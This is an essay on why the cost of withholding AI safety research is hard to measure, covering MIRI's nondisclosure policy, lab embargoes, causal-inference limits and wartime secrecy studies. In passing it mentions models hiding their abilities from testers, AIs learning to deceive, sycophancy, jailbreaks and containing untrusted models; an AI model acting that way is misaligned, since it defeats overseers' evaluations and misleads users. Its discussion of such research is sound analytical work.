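# Why the costs of unpublished AI safety research are hard to measure

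## What goes unpublished, and what people say it costs

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find out when they do not. Some researchers develop training methods, such as those that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or attack it on purpose to find its weak points, which is called red-teaming. In interpretability, another large part of the field, researchers try to work out what happens inside a model from the numbers that make it up. Some of this work never reaches anyone outside the group that did it. Critics say that this slows the whole field, while others think the critics overstate the harm.

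Definitions of AI safety vary. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, includes all efforts to prevent harm from AI systems, including technical standards and organisational controls. Navaie uses "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping a very capable system's objectives compatible with human values. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, count only technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse. The definition used affects any estimate of how much safety research goes unpublished. For example, a company's unpublished work on filtering insults counts as withheld safety research under Navaie's definition, but probably not under that of Delaney, Guest and Williams.

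Universities, AI companies, non-profit organisations and government institutes all do AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025. These make up about 14% of the academic papers on generative AI in the sample and about 20% of the corporate ones. Companies matter more than their share of papers suggests, because they can study their most capable models before anyone else.

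Researchers usually publish results as papers, which they submit to conferences and journals for peer review and often post first on a preprint server, a public archive for papers that have not yet been reviewed. They post rougher findings on company blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. When companies release a new model, they also issue a system card or model card, which describes the tests they ran and what they found. These cards sometimes come late, so outsiders cannot read the results until some time after the release. By April 2025, for example, Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, although a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run its evaluations before the release.

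Even published papers can leave a lot out. Navaie found that only one of ten alignment papers in a pilot sample met the study's marker for transparency and disclosure. With ten papers and a single coder, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

The published record is a poor guide to what companies work on. Delaney and colleagues gathered the 80 safety papers they could find from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Two topics had no papers: risks from several AI systems interacting, and ways to limit the damage from a model that its developer does not trust. The lack of papers could mean that nobody at the three companies was working on these topics, or that people were but did not publish. Delaney and colleagues call the omission of unpublished work "potentially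 a significant limitation" of their method. They also suspect that the gap differs by topic, because publishing interpretability results raises few problems, while describing a defence may teach attackers how to defeat it.

### Five kinds of withheld result

A withheld result is a finding that is unavailable, for whatever reason, to researchers outside the group that made it. The reasons fall into five kinds, and the distinction matters because a six-month delay and permanent secrecy are unlikely to do the same amount of harm.

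A group may keep a result secret because it thinks the result would do damage in the wrong hands. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, adopted a policy of keeping most of its results internal. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* recounts that MIRI was concerned the results might speed up AI development.

Commercial and reputational secrecy protects the group itself. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. According to three former researchers, DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's own Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's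 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same reporting, that the laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in the models of its rival OpenAI, which self-interest explains less well.

Governments also have reputations to protect. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days red-teaming several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the exercise with the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence. The report was finished but never published. The magazine Wired first reported this in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.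 A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms first-hand that the report never appeared. The motive is less certain, because the claim rests on unnamed sources, NIST declined to comment, and a former NIST employee said that such studies had been "very difficult" to release under President Biden too.

An embargo delays a result but does not prevent its publication. The Financial Times report described a six-month embargo at DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* notes that the laboratory stopped other papers altogether. Because "strategic" papers are not necessarily about safety, an outsider cannot tell how much AI safety research the embargo covers. Some delays are protective. In computer security, a researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the software's developers first and the public later, once the developers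 have had time to repair it. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) described this practice, called responsible disclosure, as a possible model for AI.

Other results circulate only among trusted groups. In March 2025 all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the agreement does not appear to cover remedies. If so, a member firm may learn about a problem from a competitor but not how the competitor dealt with it, and a university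 researcher learns neither this way.

Some results are never written up at all, which makes specific examples hard to name. Delaney and colleagues mention companies "not wanting to go through the process of writing a paper" as one reason. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that researchers may not feel their engineering-heavy work is novel enough for a paper, even when many small improvements add up to real progress.

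In practice the kinds overlap. A team may have moved on to other work by the time the embargo on its paper lifts, and a company can cite a hazard when it is really worried about a competitor. The same post lists several commercial motives that would be hard to detect from outside. For example, a laboratory might withhold a safety technique that it finds too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the laboratory doesn't use it. The post's author calls parts of the discussion speculative, and this motive is a conjecture without a documented case.

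### Why safety work can be dual-use

Dual-use research is work that can serve a harmful purpose as well as its intended one. An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause harm. AI safety research raises both problems in more than one way.

Safety research can help capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, and it makes chatbots less likely to insult their users, but it also makes them far more useful. *On closed-door AI safety research* credits the method with enabling the rise of chatbots, whose profits then paid for more capabilities research. Nobody knows whether the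 world would be safer if the inventors had kept the method to themselves, and the post calls such second-order effects "fundamentally hard" to analyse. Companies still published in this area, and human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, but the count doesn't show how much more the companies withheld.

Safety work can also help people who want to misuse a system. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak informs defenders, but attackers can also follow it. The system's owner can misuse it too. In LMU Munich's *The other side of AI safety*, Ball and Hackemann warn that methods that reliably stop a model from giving out dangerous content could also stop it from giving out legitimate information, which would make them useful to a censor.

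Another worry concerns language models themselves, which learn from public text, including papers about how AI systems misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner has suggested that a model trained on many claims that AIs deceive people may become more likely to deceive them. He does not conclude that pessimists should stay quiet, and he thinks self-censorship would make little difference among the trillions of other words in the training data.

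Biologists faced the same general problem much earlier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the dispute that began in 2011 over experiments with H5N1 bird flu as precedents for limiting the spread of dangerous work. It argues that AI makes the problem worse, because systems that produce new knowledge quickly could spread dangerous information too widely to recall. One reason for caution is that a group can publish next year what it withholds today, but it cannot unpublish. That reason is weaker if the safety work is urgent, since a lost year cannot be recovered either. The paper proposes a middle course called structured access, in which vetted researchers work with sensitive systems through a monitored connection.

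### The dispute in outline

Both camps mostly agree that secrecy does some harm, but they disagree about how much. When Axios asked Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, in 2018 whether selective openness would set research back, he answered "definitely", and called it a worthwhile trade.

*On closed-door AI safety research* makes the fullest case that a lot is lost when safety research goes unpublished. If one company doesn't share a technique that makes models safer, its competitors release models that could have been safer, and each company needs its own team to work out the same things. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing. They may repeat work that a company has already finished, or neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it.

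Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that DeepMind's new rules would hold back technological progress, in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* likewise says that companies' growing privacy slows the exchange of ideas. Both claims are about AI research as a whole. Someone worried about AI might welcome slower capabilities research and regret only slower safety research, so evidence that secrecy slows AI research overall doesn't show whether it makes anyone less safe.

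Other people argue that most unpublished work is minor, premature or soon found by others. *On closed-door AI safety research* concedes that lack of time and the small size of many improvements "likely explain the bulk" of unpublished safety work. Early findings can be wrong, and a false alarm may make people slower to heed a true one. Others may reach the same result before it is published, and some ideas spread by word of mouth in the meantime, though according to the post, talk among neighbouring laboratories probably doesn't reach those in China. Repeated work can also be useful. A second team that reaches a result by a different experiment has checked it, and a company that had to build its own safety team may understand the methods better than one that copied them from a paper.

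So the two camps can interpret the same event in opposite ways. When two laboratories separately discover the same thing, one camp sees a team's time wasted, and the other sees proof that the secret did little harm. Both can be right, because the second team lost months but the field still got the result.

Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, fits neither camp. He supports interpretability research but wants to close the part that yields enough understanding of AI systems to advance capabilities significantly. He grants that spreading insights less widely has "real research costs". He guesses that the field is not yet close to such insights and that closure would hinder its growth for now. He also guesses that, if the field succeeds, it will run into serious capabilities improvements before it delivers safety, and will need to go private before then. He would like a network of researchers across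 organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. His argument does not show whether the costs he concedes are a few wasted months or something much worse.

Working out how much secrecy harms research would require examining the withheld results, and at present only the people withholding them can do that. To show that the harm is large, someone would have to name withheld results and establish what other researchers would have done with them, and how much sooner. The opposite case would need a fair sample of withheld results, including those that never leaked, and evidence that they were trivial or mistaken, or that others had them within months. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes tracking how often laboratories publish safety papers compared with other papers, which would be useful but would count only the papers that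 came out.

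## The quantity in dispute and its missing half

The two camps disagree about the size of a difference. If Y is some measure of progress in AI safety research, the cost of withholding a result is

Cost of withholding = Y(shared) − Y(withheld)

where both terms refer to the same result and the same date. A positive number means that the field would have been further along with the result in public. The number could be zero, if nobody would have used the result, or negative, if the result was wrong and would have misled people.

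Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on a unit (a patient, a plot of land or, here, a research result) as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which he named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a ten-year-old who spends a school year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The child takes one test at the end of the year, so nobody can observe the score that the other course would have produced.

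The same goes for a research result. A laboratory either publishes it or withholds it, so either Y(shared) or Y(withheld) is always missing. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, treat estimating effects as a missing-data problem in which at least half of the potential outcomes are always missing. They add that the data contain no information about how a unit's two outcomes are related. A larger sample can therefore help estimate an average effect, but it won't show how much was lost by withholding a particular result.

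Secrecy makes the cost of withheld research harder to measure than the effect of a treatment in a medical trial, where the doctors at least know who the patients are and how they fared. An outsider often doesn't know that a withheld result exists. In that case they can't measure even the observable term, because they don't know which problem to watch or from what date.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The alternative to secrecy could be publishing a paper on the day of the discovery, publishing it six months later, or privately briefing other companies' safety teams, and the cost of secrecy is different for each. People who argue about whether a laboratory's secrecy is harmful may be comparing it with different alternatives.

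### Cost, net cost and the cost of a policy

The net cost is what remains after subtracting the harm that withholding prevented, which is also a difference between two worlds. If H measures harm, the harm prevented is H(shared) − H(withheld). When a result is withheld, the missing term is again H(shared), the harm in the world where the group published. A laboratory that says its secrecy kept a dangerous technique from attackers needs the same kind of evidence as a critic who says the secrecy held back a defence, because both are making claims about that unseen world.

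The cost and the net cost can have opposite signs. Jack Clark was claiming a positive cost and a negative net cost when he called the setback to research a worthwhile trade. To show that he was right, someone would have to express lost research and prevented harm in the same unit, and people will disagree about how to convert one into the other.

The cost of a general policy of secrecy is not the sum of the costs of withholding each result. Suppose two laboratories each hold half of a method that works only with both halves. If one stays silent, the other would change nothing by publishing its half, so each secret taken alone costs nothing, although together they cost the whole method. If each laboratory instead holds the complete method, either could supply it by publishing, so adding the two costs counts the same loss twice.

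A policy also changes which results exist. Researchers who know that nobody outside will read their work might try stranger ideas, or they might become careless. If they found something only because the policy freed them to look for it, there would have been nothing to publish without the policy. Conversely, a policy can put off recruits and donors even in a year when the group finds nothing worth hiding.

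### What the cost consists of

The cost has at least five parts. Delay is the time between when other researchers could have had a result and when they get it. Duplicated effort is the work they put into a problem that someone has already solved. Lost follow-on work is the research that would have built on the result. Uncorrected errors are mistakes that an outside reader would have caught and that the group may keep building on. Lost recruits and feedback come from people who would have joined the group, or sent it a better idea, if they had read its work. These parts overlap. Much of the lost follow-on work results from delay, and errors survive partly because feedback is missing, so adding up five separate estimates will count some losses twice.

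An invented example shows why duplicated effort and delay should be counted separately. A company finds a way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, and keeps the method to itself. Three outside groups, unaware of this, each spend six researcher-months on the same problem (one person for six months, or three people for two). One group succeeds and publishes T months after the company could have. The duplicated effort is 3 × 6 = 18 researcher-months, whatever T is. If five other researchers would have worked full-time with the method from the day it came out, their work starts T months late, which delays 5 × T researcher-months of follow-on work.

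| Time until an outside group publishes | Duplicated effort | Follow-on work put off |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 months | 18 researcher-months | 10 researcher-months |
| T = 14 months | 18 researcher-months | 70 researcher-months |
| Never (all three groups give up) | 18 researcher-months | All of it, unless another method takes its place |

The three groups' wasted work is a larger loss than a two-month delay but a far smaller one than a fourteen-month delay, and it hardly matters if nobody ever succeeds. The groups' timesheets look the same in all three cases. So a critic who counts duplicated work, which is easier to count than delay, may be measuring the smaller part of the loss.

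The harm from delay may not rise steadily with T. Suppose another company releases a powerful model in month 12, and its testers would have used the detection method. A two-month delay leaves them ten months to prepare, but a fourteen-month delay means they test the model without the method. If the model was hiding something, those extra twelve months could matter more than everything else in the table.

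Even the figure of 18 researcher-months is uncertain. If the company had published, each outside group would still have spent time reading and checking the paper, perhaps one person-month, which would reduce the saving to 15. If the successful group also keeps quiet, the delay continues past T. Nobody knows T while a real secret lasts, so an estimate has to rely on how long outsiders took to rediscover other secrets.

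### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

MIRI's general policy of secrecy is probably the best documented in AI safety, because MIRI set out its reasons and expected costs at the start and later reported how the work had gone.

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, hoping to find an alternative to gradient descent that would produce AI systems people could understand and direct from the outset. Developers make most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little until its outputs improve, but leaves even the developers unsure how the finished model works. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with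 tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent organisation to no longer publish all its findings openly.

One reason was the fear of helping capabilities research, which Soares explained with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through every calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make anything faster, and its inventor could publish without worry. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's insights would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Because finding out might take years, he argued for caution and possibly very long delays in publishing.

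Soares also expected MIRI to make faster progress if its researchers spent less time explaining themselves. He reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet thought through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them explore an idea before considering whether to publish it.

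He also doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, whose laboratory records held good intuitions about electromagnetism that were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

Soares then listed the costs. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would speed up other people's work less and get less feedback from them. Donors would have less information, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. "We expect these costs to be substantial", he wrote. MIRI would try to make up for some of the recruiting losses, and he was not very worried about the effect on others' progress, but he expected MIRI to bear the remaining costs more or less in full. Elsewhere in the post he granted that late release gives other people less time to build on a result and makes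 duplicated work more likely. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up" overall.

That prediction was about MIRI's own research, whereas the dispute over secrecy is about the whole field. For the field, Soares relied mainly on his view that outsiders had little use for the unfinished work. He may well have been right, since he had watched people misunderstand MIRI's earlier papers. But the policy also kept outsiders from checking whether the new work was any different.

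Clark told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate "data for the community" about its consequences. The first data were MIRI's own progress reports. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called progress on the new research "steady and significant", though much slower than the staff would have liked. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had again been slower than expected, but that it felt steady and he expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

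A year later MIRI (2020) reported Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the domain was inherently too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to different experiments. In the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

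An outsider can infer very little about secrecy from the failure. A reader at another institute might have spotted a flaw in the theory in 2018 and saved MIRI two years of work. It is just as possible that the problem was too hard for anyone, with or without outside readers. Secrecy may even have sped up the work, as Soares predicted, in which case an open MIRI would have reached the same disappointment later. The public evidence fits all three possibilities. Soares did not name secrecy among his possible explanations, but a lack of outside criticism could cause a project to be badly executed or a flaw in a theory to go unnoticed. An outsider would need the technical details to choose between the explanations, and the policy kept those private. MIRI's published papers are no substitute, because MIRI called its public work unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

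The failure doesn't make the cost of withholding zero either, because knowing about a failed attempt can keep other people from repeating it. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it failed or succeeded. Anyone who later tried the same approach lacked that knowledge, though there may not have been many such people. Soares wrote that most of the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about its theories. With a small audience, withholding research causes less duplicated effort and prevents less follow-on work.

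The costs to MIRI are easier to trace. At the end of 2017, it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was due to start in February. The policy was in force for about half of that period and evidently did not stop recruitment, though nobody can count the people it may have deterred from applying.

The effect on donations is also hard to measure. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in about $601,000 against a goal of $1 million, after $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors told the institute that they disagreed with its nondisclosure policy, or that they could not judge work they could not read. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists this as one of eight possible causes, along with lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and the luck of a few large gifts, and adds that "we don't know the relative strength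 of these factors". MIRI still had larger funders, and received $4.38 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020. The donors' accounts are decent evidence that secrecy cost MIRI some money, but the $1.9 million drop from 2017 to 2019 doesn't show how much.

### Why the usual substitutes fail

When one potential outcome is missing, researchers look for a substitute. They can use the same group at an earlier time, a different group, the judgement of the people involved, or a part of the world the treatment did not reach. Each substitute rests on assumptions that, as Holland notes, researchers usually cannot test.

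A before-and-after comparison needs two assumptions. The first, which Holland calls temporal stability, is that the outcome under the old condition would have been the same whenever someone measured it. The second, causal transience, is that the old condition has no lasting effect on the unit. A light switch satisfies both, so anyone can learn what it does by flicking it.

A research institute meets neither condition. MIRI changed its research programme in 2017, a year before it changed its publication policy in November 2018. Its research team doubled in the two years to December 2019. In March 2020 the pandemic led it to move most of its operations to rural areas. MIRI reported that living in small groups there made research feel faster and led to more changes of direction, the biggest being the decision to turn away from the 2017 programme. Comparing MIRI before and after the policy change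 would therefore confuse the effects of secrecy with those of a new topic, many new colleagues and a new place to live.

Transience fails because people remember what they have read. When a laboratory stops publishing after years of openness, outsiders go on using its old papers, and some of the follow-on work appears only after the laboratory has stopped. The first years of a secrecy policy are therefore likely to look less harmful than they are.

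Another option is to compare results that groups published with results they withheld. This works only if the decision to withhold a result is unrelated to what the result would have led to. Ding and Li call such a decision process ignorable. Deciding by coin toss would make the process ignorable, but outside an experiment the data can't confirm that it is. Withheld results are not a random sample, because laboratories withhold a result when it looks dangerous, would help a competitor, embarrasses them or seems too slight to write up, and all of these reasons are connected with what would happen if they published it.

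Comparing published results with withheld ones can hide the loss from secrecy or exaggerate it. Suppose, for illustration, that sharing any result adds 3 units of progress. Laboratories publish middling results, which would have produced 2 units in secret and produce 5 in public. They withhold their best results, which produce 6 units through internal use alone. An outsider who compares 5 with 6 concludes that secrecy helps a little, although withholding each result lost 3 units. Now suppose instead that the withheld results are scraps that nobody had time to write up, and that they produce nothing in secret. The outsider compares 5 with 0 and estimates a loss of 5 units, when the loss is still 3. Holland gives the general rule that, when the effect is constant, the comparison is wrong by exactly the difference between what the two sets would have produced without the treatment, which here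 is sharing.

Laboratories withhold some of their best results and many minor ones, so an outsider can't tell which way a comparison of withheld and published results is biased. The standard remedy is to match each withheld result to a published one that is equally important and hazardous, but someone would have to read the withheld results to do this. Researchers in other fields have sometimes made a fair comparison, usually with access that outsiders to AI companies lack.

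Comparing whole organisations has the same problem. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, an unusual choice in AI, and looked for alternatives to the methods almost everyone else relied on. If an open institute made more progress over the same years, its openness would be only one of many possible explanations.

Insiders could supply valuable evidence, such as dates and timesheets. They know what the withheld result is and how long it took, and when a competitor publishes, they can tell whether the paper contains the same idea. But they have never seen Y(shared), the outcome if the work had been published, either, so they have to imagine what outsiders would have done with it.

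MIRI's record gives some reason for caution about insiders' forecasts. In late 2019 Soares expected exciting results fairly soon from work that he saw every day, but within about a year he had given up on it as a main effort. This was an honest mistake, as he was open about the slow progress and his own uncertainty. Estimating how outsiders would have used the same work is harder, and no later event would correct the estimate. The evidence from the closed retreats has a related weakness, because Soares reports that the researchers felt freer but doesn't compare the ideas that came out of open and closed sessions. Insiders also have a stake in the answer, since people who chose a policy have a reason to think well of it and researchers whose papers are embargoed have a reason to think badly of it.

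Questioning staff more systematically would help a little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as quickly as capabilities research, and describes staff surveys as one of the most straightforward ways to do so. A similar survey could ask staff how many safety results they had left unpublished and why. We would then know more about what happens inside companies, but not what outsiders would have done with those results.

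The remaining option is a control group, some part of the field that secrecy did not affect. Ding and Li call the standard assumption behind control groups "no interference", meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. For example, a pill taken by one patient does not affect the patient in the next bed.

Ideas spread easily through a field as small as AI safety. In 2019 MIRI reported that one of its researchers had written an essay with a MIRI research associate based at DeepMind, that two of its new staff members had spent time at OpenAI, and that a series of workshops had supplied recruits to other safety organisations as well as its own. A year later it listed a paper that another of its associates, from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had written with three DeepMind researchers. People who move around like this probably carry some unpublished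 ideas with them, whatever the formal policy, so secrecy does less harm than the policy alone would suggest.

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still read everyone else's papers, and may keep up with open laboratories for that reason. Comparing the two would then make secrecy seem harmless, even though the closed laboratory relies on papers that would no longer appear if every laboratory stopped publishing.

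Interference multiplies the missing data. Each result would otherwise have two potential outcomes, but under interference the outcome depends on what every group does with every result. Ten results can be shared or withheld in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, only one of which actually happens. Statisticians have developed methods for such cases, but these require further assumptions. *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018), for example, assumes that the treatment a unit receives is independent of its potential outcomes, an assumption that fails when laboratories choose what to withhold. Comparing against a group too remote for the ideas to reach doesn't help much either, because a team that never reads the field's papers or meets its members is likely to differ from the rest in too many other ways to be a good control.

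### Progress in what?

So far Y has stood for a number, but AI safety has no agreed unit of progress. The invented example used researcher-months because they are easy to count, but they measure effort, and eighteen researcher-months can produce a breakthrough or nothing.

The obvious alternative is a benchmark, a standard set of tests that gives each model a score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, of which only 7 qualify for its "popular" tier, and counts 137 code repositories that have gone stale. With so few benchmarks in common use, two researchers asking whether models became safer in a given year may well pick different ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how the tests relate to the real world. They recommend,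 among other things, working out which aspects of safety can be measured at all.

Even a well-kept benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with both. On those tests, a larger model tends to score as safer even if nobody has done any safety research. If scores rise in the year after a laboratory publishes a safety technique, the cause may be the technique, or it may be that competitors trained their models with more computing power. The relation also varies by subject, since truthfulness scores improve with capability, bias scores are only weakly related to it, and scores for sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) worsen. Someone who uses sycophancy scores as Y could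 therefore conclude that the field regressed in the same year that someone using truthfulness scores concludes it advanced.

Theoretical work may not affect any benchmark. One of MIRI's best-known published results, logical induction, describes how an ideal reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory, though he granted that machine-learning researchers do not use it. If MIRI had left it unpublished, the loss would have been almost zero if Y counts practical use, but might have been large if Y counts understanding.

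People who disagree about Y can even disagree about whether withholding research did harm or good. *Safetywashing* concludes that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. A reader who accepts this might think that MIRI helped the field by not publishing its theories. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* regards most other people's work as either missing the core difficulties or assuming them away. A reader who agrees with MIRI would not much mind if companies withheld a good deal of what they now publish. Even if these two readers could see everything that would have happened had everyone published everything, they would still disagree about how much harm secrecy had done.

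## How the cost of secrecy has been measured in other fields

Nobody can observe the cost of withholding a single result, but researchers can estimate an average cost if they have a fair comparison group. They have found such groups in wartime patents, the scientific rift of the First World War and a programming contest. However, all three cases had features that AI safety research mostly lacks.

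### Two wars as natural experiments

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to impose secrecy on any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not get a patent or appeal the order, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on inventions in areas such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted most of the orders still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden change to estimate the cost of the secrecy.

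Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications from the records of three government agencies, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He measured follow-on invention mainly by citations, the references that later patents make to related earlier ones. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials picked out the important inventions. The average patent in his data received 4.6 citations, and a formerly secret one received about 2.5 more than patents of the same class and filing year that officials had never reviewed. Someone who ignored how the inventions were selected would conclude from this gap that secrecy made them more influential.

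He therefore compared long secrets with short ones. A secrecy order delayed a patent by about 2.5 years if the inventor applied in 1940, but by only about 0.2 years, which could be chance, if the inventor applied in 1945. Officials had also reviewed and cleared thousands of applications. If they used the same standard throughout the war, the difference in importance between secret and cleared inventions should have been about the same in 1940 as in 1945. A change in how often secret inventions were cited relative to cleared ones would then reflect how long the secrecy lasted.

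The clearest results come from about 125,000 patents whose owners were not contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. About 86% of these patents were cited at least once by 1979. Among those filed in 1940, secret patents were 6.5 percentage points less likely than cleared ones to be cited, with a standard error of 3.3. Among those filed in 1945, secret patents were slightly more likely to be cited. The difference between secret and cleared patents shifted by 12.9 points between the two years, with a standard error of 4.4. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the effect of the longer secrecy could plausibly be anything from 4 to 22 points.

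Two further results suggest that outsiders cited secret patents less because they didn't know about them. Secrecy did not reduce owners' citations of their own secret patents, which they knew about. Patents kept secret for less time were also more likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but finds little sign that inventors forgot the secret ideas permanently.

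The estimate has several weaknesses:

- In the full sample, which includes the contractors, the shift between 1940 and 1945 was only 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.7. For the contractors alone, Gross found no effect.
- The Patent Office printed citations only from February 1947, so the data omit the earliest follow-on work. As a check, Gross traced 561 new words from the titles of non-contractors' patents. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than others, and those from 1943 and 1944 did not have this handicap, but few of the words came from secret patents.
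- Officials ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. Gross argues that if they had become less selective, his estimate would be too low.
- The total effect on American invention is unknown. The technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and no clean control group exists for them.

Secrecy also affected where firms later patented. For every additional 10% of a firm's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, its chance of patenting in that field fell by 2.7 percentage points in 1946–50 (standard error 0.9), and the effect was nearly as large ten years later. It was largest for small firms. Gross cannot be certain whether firms stopped inventing or stopped applying for patents. Secrecy kept products off the market too. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared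 in the catalogues of the manufacturer Du Pont in 1944 or 1946, while about a tenth of comparable terms did.

The First World War provides evidence about a whole community losing access to research. It cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers, and Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the loss of access partly from the dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on journals when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still close to 150 in 1919. Every international conference excluded Germans in 1919, and about half did in 1924 and 1925.

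Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for research from the author's own country (standard error 3.3), a decline of about 85%. Scientists continued to cite the enemy's pre-war papers as before, which suggests that they had not seen the new ones, rather than that they knew of them and refused to cite them. Scientists in neutral countries, who faced no boycott, did not cut their citations of foreign research in this way.

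To find out whether the break reduced scientific output, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German research, while American biologists had mostly used American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% (0.1 standard deviations) relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, the decline for scientists who had relied on research from the enemy camp was statistically significant. Scientists cut off from the best foreign work also produced less research of the kind that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents.

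Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much as the less productive half. An average over all scientists and papers would therefore hide most of the losses.

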